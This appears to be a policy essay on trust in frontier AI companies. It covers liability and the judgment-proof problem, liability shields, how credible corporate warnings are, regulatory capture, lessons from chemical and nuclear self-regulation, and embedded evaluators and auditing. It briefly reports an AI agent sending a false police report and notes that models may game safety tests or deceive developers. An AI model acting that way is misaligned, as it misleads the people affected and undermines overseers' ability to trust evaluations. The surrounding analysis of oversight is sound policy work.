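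Plaintiffs who win in court can collect only what the company has. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. A $2 billion precaution that removed the risk would be worthwhile for society, but the threat of a lawsuit gives the company no financial reason to take it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It makes liability a weaker deterrent for larger harms, because the company's assets cover a smaller share of the damage.

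Compensation also comes after the harm, and in an extreme catastrophe there may be no court left to award it. Courts can sometimes order a company to stop a dangerous practice before it causes harm. In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other organizations asked a California court for such an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Hugging Face hack and later incidents, including one in which an AI agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

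The organizations face at least two obstacles. California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, though the state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organization may qualify if it diverted resources to fight the practice it is challenging. The organizations would also have to persuade a judge to decide how a frontier laboratory should contain its agents, a technical job that legislatures normally give to a regulator. Even this suit came after something had gone wrong, and it looks preventive only because the incidents so far have been small compared with what the plaintiffs fear.

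### Three ways to strengthen liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts use punitive damages to hold companies liable for the risk of catastrophes that no company could pay for. When a small accident shows that a company was running a much larger risk, the jury would make it pay damages for the larger risk too.

In the example above, the company would not pay for $9.5 billion of expected harm. If there is a 1-in-10 chance that the same carelessness causes a small accident first, the punitive award for that accident would have to be $95 billion. If the accident did $100 million of damage, the award would be 950 times the compensation. The Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation will be constitutional. At nine to one, the company would pay $900 million in punitive damages, about 1% of what the theory requires. Weil's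 proposal would therefore probably need at least new legislation, and perhaps a change in the Supreme Court's position.

He also recommends compulsory insurance. An insurer with billions at stake would want to inspect the company and could charge more for bad practices. That would work before any accident and wouldn't depend on a jury. But the insurer can also go bankrupt, and a policy with a $10 billion limit gives it no reason to care whether a disaster costs $10 billion or $10 trillion. Insurance would help most if the precautions against moderate accidents also prevent extreme ones. Insurers' recent retreat from covering AI also suggests that the government might have to provide some of the cover.

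A third idea is to judge a company against its own safety policy. If it promised to run a test before release and skipped it, a jury can see the lapse without deciding how AI should be built. American courts generally admit such policies as evidence of negligence but don't treat a breach as proof. The states' suits already do something similar in alleging deception, citing OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to give more of its computing power to safety research. But a company can lower its legal risk by promising less. A law that set a minimum standard would remove much of that incentive.

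### Liability shields

An industry that fears juries can ask legislators to protect it from lawsuits. By the early 2000s, more than 30 American cities and counties had sued gun makers over the cost of gun violence. In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most suits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their products. The act also required courts to dismiss such suits that were already under way.

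The law has exceptions, including for defective guns and for sellers who knowingly break a law on gun sales or marketing. Families of children murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School used the marketing exception against Remington, and the bankrupt company's insurers paid them $73 million in 2022. Mexico made a similar argument, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected its suit in 2025. The law's protection matters more because guns are also exempt from federal consumer product safety rules, so neither a safety regulator nor, in most cases, a jury can make a manufacturer change a design.

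Several recent proposals would give AI developers some protection of their own:

- Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act (2025) would protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models and make mistakes, provided the developer publishes specified information about the model.
- Illinois's SB 3444 (2026), which OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed, would protect frontier developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause $1 billion of damage. The developer would have to publish safety reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.
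- The White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress stop states from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. This is the closest to the gun law.

Supporters of a liability shield can argue that a company shouldn't pay for a stranger's crime and that juries are bad at setting technical standards. Goldman thinks plaintiffs' lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". These arguments are strongest where a regulator sets the standards instead. Without a regulator, a shield removes one of the few binding constraints on the companies without replacing it.

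Under the Illinois bill, publishing safety reports would also help a company avoid liability even if it had been careless, whereas in a negligence case a jury can judge a company against its published safety policy. Someone who already distrusts AI companies would probably see the bill as proof that they don't believe their own assurances. In 2005 gun makers had millions of gun owners on their side, and AI companies have no comparable group of voters. They may therefore have a better chance of winning protection through a clause in a long federal bill than through a separate shield law, which opponents can easily explain to the public. In 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed the opposite of a shield, a federal right to sue AI developers for defective products.

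## How distrust affects the companies' own safety warnings and proposals

OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for disasters, but its leaders warn that AI could escape human control. On 30 November 2026, two of its co-founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his proposals for legislation the same day. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, described the companies as begging to be stopped and suggested that "maybe we should believe them". Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, so it is unclear how much their warnings should change anyone's mind.

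### What a warning is worth

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and then its developer warns that it is. How much the warning should change that estimate depends on how often the developer would give the same warning about a safe system.

Suppose someone thinks an AI system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that the company developing it warns about 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. Out of 100 such systems, the company would warn about 16 of the 20 dangerous ones and 8 of the 80 safe ones. Since 16 of the 24 warnings would be correct, a warning should raise the person's estimate to 67%. But if they suspect the company also warns for profit or publicity, they might think it warns about 60% of safe systems. It would then give 48 false warnings, only 16 of the 64 warnings would be correct, and a warning should raise their estimate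 only to 25%.

| What she thinks of the company | Warns if there is danger | Warns if there is none | Her belief after a warning | Her belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly honest | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
| Often warns for profit or publicity | 80% | 60% | 25% | 11% |
| Warns regardless of the danger | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Officials who distrust a company are also less reassured when it reports no safety incidents. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Amodei attended a gathering with President Trump in late September without disclosing safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials on 8 October. It says it briefed them once its reviews were complete, but one official said "they were hiding the ball".

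A second warning from someone with no stake can make up for most of the lost information. If the woman's belief has reached 25% and she then hears the same warning from an academic who is as reliable as the honest company in the table, her belief should rise to 73%. This assumes the academic isn't just repeating what the company said.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over our future. So a legislator who ignores everything the companies say still has a reason to take the danger seriously.

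Psychologists have tested how the source of a message affects belief, though mostly on topics other than AI. In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles with different bylines. One, about atomic submarines, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Across all the articles, a net 23% of students moved towards the article's view when they trusted the source, compared with 7% when they didn't. Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the argument better than who had made it.

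A distrusted source can also be persuasive when it argues against its own interests. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster and colleagues, a convicted criminal persuaded readers when he argued for more powerful prosecutors, but not when he argued for weaker ones. So the effect of an AI company's warning should depend on what people think the company gains from it. People have more reason to believe a warning if they think it frightens customers away than if they think it advertises a powerful product. Researchers could test this directly by showing people the same warning about AI from a chief executive, an academic and a former employee.

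### Costly signals

A company can make its warning more believable by doing something it would not do unless it believed the warning. Economists call this a costly signal. Suppose that delaying a model costs $1 billion and earns good publicity worth $200 million. A company that privately thinks the danger is hype won't delay, because it would lose $800 million, but a company that expects the delay to prevent a far more expensive disaster will. The signal fails if the publicity is worth more than the delay costs, or if the company had to delay anyway because its chips were late.

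David Sacks in effect demanded such a signal in September, when Amodei first called for slower development. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down, and to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. The challenge is fair, since calling for a slowdown is much easier than slowing down. But a company might sincerely believe in the danger and still refuse to slow down alone, because it would fall behind while its rivals kept building the same systems, so its refusal is weak evidence that it is lying. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also notes that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

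Anthropic has since taken some steps alone. VandeHei and Allen report that it pushed back its release schedule and delayed its next model's pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, by six weeks. It has also given outside evaluators access to its work. These steps are better evidence than an essay, but outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay cost or whether Anthropic would have been ready to start on time. It is similarly hard for them to check the claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

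The warnings hurt the companies politically. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary", and Curi found that even officials who favor AI wish its leaders would talk less about catastrophe. If Anthropic issued its warnings only to gain support in Washington, it would probably have stopped by now, though the warnings might still impress investors or recruits.

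Even when a company makes a large sacrifice to back up its warning, this shows only that the company believes the warning. It could still be wrong about the danger or about the remedy.

### Amodei's proposals and the capture charge

In his November essay, Amodei names five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that helps to build better AI, and "pacing the frontier". Under his plan, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

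Sacks called the plan obvious "regulatory capture", according to VandeHei and Allen. His argument, with its unstated steps filled in, goes roughly like this:

1. The cost of complying with the rules is mostly fixed, and the leading companies can afford it.
2. The same cost is a heavier burden for smaller rivals.
3. The leading companies therefore gain from the rules, which is why they support them.
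4. Legislators should therefore reject the rules.

The first step is plausible, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion but 10% for one that earns $100 million.

The second step depends on which companies the rules cover. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. In a statement defending Anthropic's support for the law, Amodei said the company backed that exemption to protect startups. The law imposes no direct costs on exempt startups, although they may worry about having to comply if they grow.

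The evidence about Anthropic's motives is mixed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the AI race, so it might gain from a slowdown that kept the companies in their current order. Amodei's September essay says that coordinated pacing would give developers more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is in tension with his claim in August that Anthropic tries to make proposals that disadvantage frontier companies. Both could be true, since a law could cost every leading company money without changing which one is ahead.

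Alexander replies that AI leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies to protect. This is good evidence that they believe in the danger, but weaker evidence about the bills they write now, because someone can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still prefer the version of a safety law that suits his company.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three. The economist Bruce Yandle showed why in 1983, using laws against selling alcohol on Sundays as an example. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because they closed legal sellers for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a law that also benefited the bootleggers. "Bootleggers and Baptists" is now a common name for such alliances. The bootleggers' profits partly explain why the law passed, but they don't show whether it was good for the town.

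Critics of AI legislation tend to cast safety campaigners as the "Baptists", who support rules on moral grounds, and the leading companies as the "bootleggers", who stand to profit from them. Anthropic is unusual because it fits both roles, making the moral argument for rules that might also help it commercially.

Self-interest often shows up in the details of a rule. In 1977, Congress in effect required new coal-fired power plants to install equipment that removes sulfur from their smoke, even if they burned low-sulfur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, and eastern producers of high-sulfur coal wanted to stop their customers from switching to cleaner western coal. A limit on emissions would have let power plants choose the cheaper way to comply. Anyone who read the law could see the problem without knowing what the coal companies intended.

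### Checking the text of a bill

In October, Anthropic circulated in Congress a draft safety bill that critics could check. It classed models as frontier systems if their training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computation. Sacks said that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

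He has a point, because a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the cost halves every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today will cost $10 million in four years. But Congress could amend the bill to raise the threshold over time or add a revenue exemption like California's, so the flaw is not a reason to reject it.

Exempting small companies could leave out models that worry safety advocates. VandeHei and Allen note that these advocates are especially concerned about small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has accused OpenAI of seeking rules only for models above some threshold, which leaves out the products it already sells. She thinks companies support narrow rules to head off bolder ones. Raising the threshold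 would address Sacks's complaint but strengthen hers. Since critics can call either a high or a low threshold self-serving, the threshold alone can't prove regulatory capture.

Two other parts of Anthropic's bill drew criticism. The bill would preempt state AI laws, which the company had broadly opposed doing, and it defined a catastrophic incident as one causing at least 50 deaths. Anthropic says it opposes preemption unless strict federal rules replace the state laws, and California's law also defines catastrophe partly by the number of deaths. Curi reports that a senior Anthropic policy official then walked back parts of the bill, which made people in Washington trust the company less. Distrust led critics to read the bill closely, but it also meant that Anthropic got little credit for changing it.

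People who accuse AI companies of seeking regulatory capture have interests too. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups opposed to regulation have promoted the idea that AI safety is a corporate plot. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in startups benefit when startups escape regulation. Having interests at stake doesn't make Sacks wrong about the threshold or Amodei wrong about embedded evaluators.

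Sacks wants product liability, rather than an approval system, to discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But liability is weakest for the disasters Amodei warns about, because a company can't pay damages that exceed its assets, which is known as the judgment-proof problem.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses the firm of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. About 430 people had signed it by the following evening, according to Frank (2026) in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*.

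The signers disagree about much else in AI. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the law professor Lawrence Lessig, the PauseAI founder Joep Meindertsma, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster. Some signers run their own technology companies, but that doesn't explain why philosophers and mathematicians also signed.

Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists three charges from the organizers:

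- Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while presenting this ability to investors as a core advantage.
- In February, it weakened its safety policy by dropping commitments to pause on its own.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Amodei's essay, published twelve days later, addresses the first charge, whether or not he had the statement in mind. He argues that a leading company can push its rivals to adopt better safety practices, and says that other companies take an interest in a practice when they hear from job candidates who chose Anthropic because of it. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and that the company has made many mistakes. His defense works only if the safety improvements at rival companies outweigh the danger from a faster race, and his examples don't show that they do.

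The dropped commitments damage Anthropic's credibility more. Pausing even if rivals carry on could be very expensive, so a company would hesitate to promise this unless it took the danger seriously. Withdrawing the promise weakens the evidence that Anthropic does, although its later commitment to embedded evaluators partly makes up for that. Critics could check the lobbying charge clause by clause.

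Nate Soares, one of the signers, writing as So8res (2026), argues more broadly in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that anyone who builds a dangerous technology because they expect to do it more safely than others must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. He is unsure whether it is right to build it for that reason at all.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) examined who had signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until it is safe and has public support. Six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed, but none of those companies' leaders had. The head of the Chinese company z.AI did sign. The absence of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is consistent with his opposition to a pause, but it shows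 that his warnings have not led him to support the strongest remedy.

Other critics object to the focus on catastrophe. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that Anthropic has paid too little attention to harm from existing chatbots and has used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Some also worry that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk did not make participants less concerned about present harms.

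Corporate safety documents may serve the companies' interests. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) analyzed the language of 75 such documents from three AI companies and found that they present the companies as responsible stewards while leaving it unclear who is accountable and limiting outside oversight. This kind of analysis relies on the researchers' interpretation and can't show whether readers are persuaded, though polls on trust suggest that most are not.

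### Whether warning makes a company less trusted

The MisAnthropic Statement says that Anthropic's rivals are also racing to build superintelligence, but it singles out Anthropic because the company claims to be different. A company that never says its technology is dangerous is harder to accuse of hypocrisy. This gives executives a reason to say less about the dangers, which would leave the public worse informed.

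The wider public shows little sign of punishing Anthropic in the same way. In Morning Consult's spring survey, Anthropic and OpenAI had almost the same net trust, but far fewer people had an opinion of Anthropic. Assuming everyone with an opinion either trusted or distrusted the company, about 65% of people with an opinion of Anthropic trusted it, compared with 58% for OpenAI. People who have heard of Anthropic are probably unusual in other ways, and the survey took place before the arguments of the autumn. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that the company that warns most is distrusted most. That idea seems truer of experts and politicians than of ordinary Americans.

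### Why people worry about AI and distrust those who warn of it

In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were concerned about AI threatening human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so at least 47% held both views. This seems to contradict the calculation above, in which distrust makes a warning less convincing.

But the poll measures how concerned people are, not how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 20% or 25% has good reason to be very concerned. People may also have formed their views from news about the Hugging Face hack, from independent scientists or from films, rather than from the companies.

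Distrust can also increase the fear directly, because the danger depends partly on how careful the developers are. Suppose a person who trusts the companies initially sees a 10% chance of danger, while a person who thinks they are reckless sees a 30% chance. If both hear a company's warning and judge it by the first two rows of the table, the trusting person's estimate should rise to 47% and the distrustful person's only to 36%. The distrustful person learns less from the warning but was more worried to begin with. Measuring concern before and after a warning, among people who trust AI leaders and people who don't, would help separate these effects.

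The Quinnipiac University Poll also found that 52% of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. This fits the explanation above, since distrust of the people who control AI may be part of why the larger group fears AI.

Karpf takes a similar position in his reply to Amodei. He is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to letting the industry police itself. A voter who agrees with him can believe Amodei's warning and still think Amodei has too much power, so the problem is one of legitimacy as well as trust. That voter might support Amodei's plan to let the government block dangerous models, but would probably want someone other than Anthropic to write the bill.

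## Whether voluntary rules and outside auditors restore trust

A company can try to earn more public trust without waiting for Congress, by adopting its own rules or by letting outsiders inspect its work and publish what they find. AI companies have tried both. The chemical and nuclear power industries tried similar measures after disasters decades ago, and researchers have had time to study the results.

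### Why distrusted industries regulate themselves

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, including companies with good safety records. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's own polls found that most people, except those living within a few miles of a plant, did not distinguish one company from another.

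A careful company that shares a reputation with its rivals is hurt by their accidents and can do little alone to prevent them. Joint rules might make the rivals more careful, and visible self-discipline might persuade legislators that they don't need to pass a law. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found such codes only in industries that citizens and government thought lacked self-control, could not be trusted or were inherently unsafe. AI companies probably share a reputation too, since most Americans distrust AI leaders as a group but have no opinion of Anthropic.

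But a shared reputation also gives each company a reason to leave safety work to the others. Suppose ten companies share the losses from a damaged reputation equally, and one of them could spend $3 million on a safety program that would save the industry $10 million in expected losses. That company would get back only $1 million, so it would lose $2 million by paying for the program. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses this free riding and two related problems. Careless firms may join a program to hide among careful ones, and members may adopt the rules on paper without following them.

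### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade group, created Responsible Care in October 1989 and required every member to adopt it. The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Members graded themselves each year, and no outsider had to check the grades. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote about the program, the association had never expelled a member for breaking the rules.

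To find out whether the program worked, King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of the toxic emissions that American manufacturers must report. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They measured performance in three steps:

1. They added up each facility's emissions of 246 chemicals, giving more weight to the more toxic ones.
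2. They predicted what a facility of that size in that line of business would emit, and recorded how far the real figure was above or below the prediction.
3. They averaged these gaps for each company and measured how the average changed from year to year.

Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program tended to be larger and better known than other chemical companies, and dirtier than others in the same line of business. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 members improved more slowly than non-members. Non-members sped up, while members improved no faster than they had before the program began.

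That doesn't prove that joining made companies worse. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But that comparison is weak because it relies only on the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would make them look dirtier. King and Lenox are fairly confident that the program did not speed up its members' improvement, and more cautious about whether it slowed that improvement.

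King and Lenox also measured routine pollution, but it was an accident that had most damaged the industry's reputation. In 2013 the economists Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership in Responsible Care cut accidents at chemical plants by more than half. If they are right, the program did better at preventing accidents, the problem most like a serious AI incident, than at reducing routine pollution.

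King and Lenox suggest that programs like this may disappoint because a trade association can improve its members' reputation by changing what people think of their pollution, without reducing it. The chemical companies were protecting their reputation, unlike fishermen who agree to limit their catch to protect the fish they live on.

The industry later tightened the program. By 2002 it had replaced the original codes and added a mandatory security program that third parties would verify, an industry spokesman said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King credits the research with helping to bring about reform and concludes that effective programs usually have impartial checks and outside pressure, such as the threat of a law.

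### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth account of what followed, Rees considers this self-regulation surprisingly successful.

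The plants fund INPO, but INPO grades each plant after sending a team of experienced plant operators to inspect it. Devanney, a commentator who thinks far less of the government's inspectors, says these operators know where problems are likely to be. At a closed meeting once a year, the industry's chief executives learned how their plants compared, so an executive with a badly run plant had to face the people who would pay if it had an accident.

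Nuclear plants would have to pay if another plant had an accident, because under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on nuclear liability, they in effect insure each other. Devanney adds that although membership of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations is voluntary in theory, a plant that refused to join would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had the power to close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice shared its own assessment of a plant with the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Rees calls the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO rarely used the threat, but executives were aware of it at every inspection.

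Both industries had peer pressure and a recent disaster to learn from. INPO's rules seem to have been binding because skilled outsiders inspected each plant, and because a company that ignored the rules risked losing its insurance or permission to operate. Wolak and Taylor, who compared nuclear power with finance, also credit INPO's thorough monitoring and strong incentives. But INPO also had the advantage of dealing with fewer companies than Responsible Care did, and government regulation limited competition between them, so a utility that spent more on safety was unlikely to lose customers to a cheaper rival.

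The evidence for INPO's success is also less rigorous, because every American nuclear plant came under INPO's inspections and nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for chemicals. Stricter government rules after the accident may explain some of the improvement.

INPO also kept its grades confidential. That may have made plant managers more open with the inspectors, but it gave the public little new reason to trust any particular plant, even if the program made plants safer.

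Like nuclear power, frontier AI has only a few companies, but the AI companies compete much harder. One that stops to fix a problem can lose its lead within months.

### Anthropic's pledge and its evaluators

Anthropic's former promise to pause unilaterally had the same weakness as Responsible Care's codes. Anthropic judged its own compliance and could rewrite the promise, as it did in February 2026.

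In October, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish all safety-relevant information because some would help criminals or competitors. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

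In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR would not have published that view if it existed to flatter the company.

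METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the redactions leave a distrustful reader with little except METR's judgment, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

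An unfavorable conclusion from METR carries no penalty. Five days after the two documents came out, Anthropic said in a securities filing that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's work may have contributed to that statement, but the timing isn't proof that it did.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. He also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those employees. METR's published disagreement partly addresses the concern about social ties, but not the one about authority, because METR can keep reviewing Anthropic only as long as Anthropic lets it.

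Money is less of a concern with METR, which took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, only free tokens for using the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But Anthropic is paying a second evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that money from a common pool or the government would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. It also concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

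### OpenAI's assessors and the White House accord

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the program that followed appears much more restrictive. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors.

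Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing how OpenAI tests its models for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the limits of the review. Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's, OpenAI must approve the staff it sends, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap because a lab's most capable models are often unreleased. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so someone with authority will at least know about any problems the public can't see.

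Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the deal. According to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

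Mowshowitz approves of all four choices, though he thinks Goodfire's work looks more like a contract to help OpenAI's researchers than an outside check. He notes that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so auditors may start work before they know what to check.

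The table compares these arrangements with INPO.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | What the public may not see | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | The nuclear plants | INPO inspects every plant | The plants' grades | Pressure from other executives, trouble with insurance, and possible referral to the regulator |
| Anthropic's former pause pledge | Anthropic | There was no outside auditor | Whatever Anthropic kept private | Anthropic would decide whether to pause |
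| METR at Anthropic | Not Anthropic, apart from free tokens | Anthropic | Non-public information, though METR can disclose that Anthropic redacted something | METR can publish its disagreement |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not OpenAI, apart from computing and equipment | OpenAI | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | A board committee sees the full findings |
| Auditors under the accord | Depends on the agreement | The company | Depends on the agreement | No legal penalty, because the accord is voluntary |

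The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was funded by the companies it inspected, which suggests that who pays the inspector matters less than whether a plant can avoid inspection. A nuclear company could not switch to a more lenient inspector or refuse INPO's inspections without risking its insurance. An AI company can still do either, even if its evaluator takes no money from it.

### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

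In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a more demanding system, in which outside experts examine companies' private information and publish conclusions that other people can rely on. They argue that transparency alone cannot tell people how far to trust a frontier AI company, because many of the important details are confidential for good reasons and most people could not interpret them. They add that other industries have a poor record of "checking their own homework".

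The audits Brundage and colleagues propose would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. Auditors would look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The proposal defines four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice. Level 2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, gives auditors more access and makes them less dependent on what the company tells them. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not feasible yet.

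The proposal would also make it harder for companies to pick friendly auditors. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around, and a new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to urgently look for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

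Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain influence and work from such a system. Their interest is a reason to look closely at the rules on independence, which would also constrain their employers.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, whereas a financial auditor checks standardized accounts against established rules. A model may do well on a safety test because its training taught it to game the test. Cotra supports outside evaluators but thinks the evidence should be public, so that researchers can argue about it and develop proper standards.

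The METR assessment gives some support to each side. Anthropic would probably not have published the evidence that METR saw, so without an outside evaluator the public would have learned less. But when experts can reasonably disagree about the same evidence, one expert's summary can't settle the matter. Audits look most useful for factual questions, such as whether a company ran a promised test. For uncertain judgments about how dangerous a model is, Cotra's case for publishing the evidence is stronger.

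### Whether a good audit can rebuild trust

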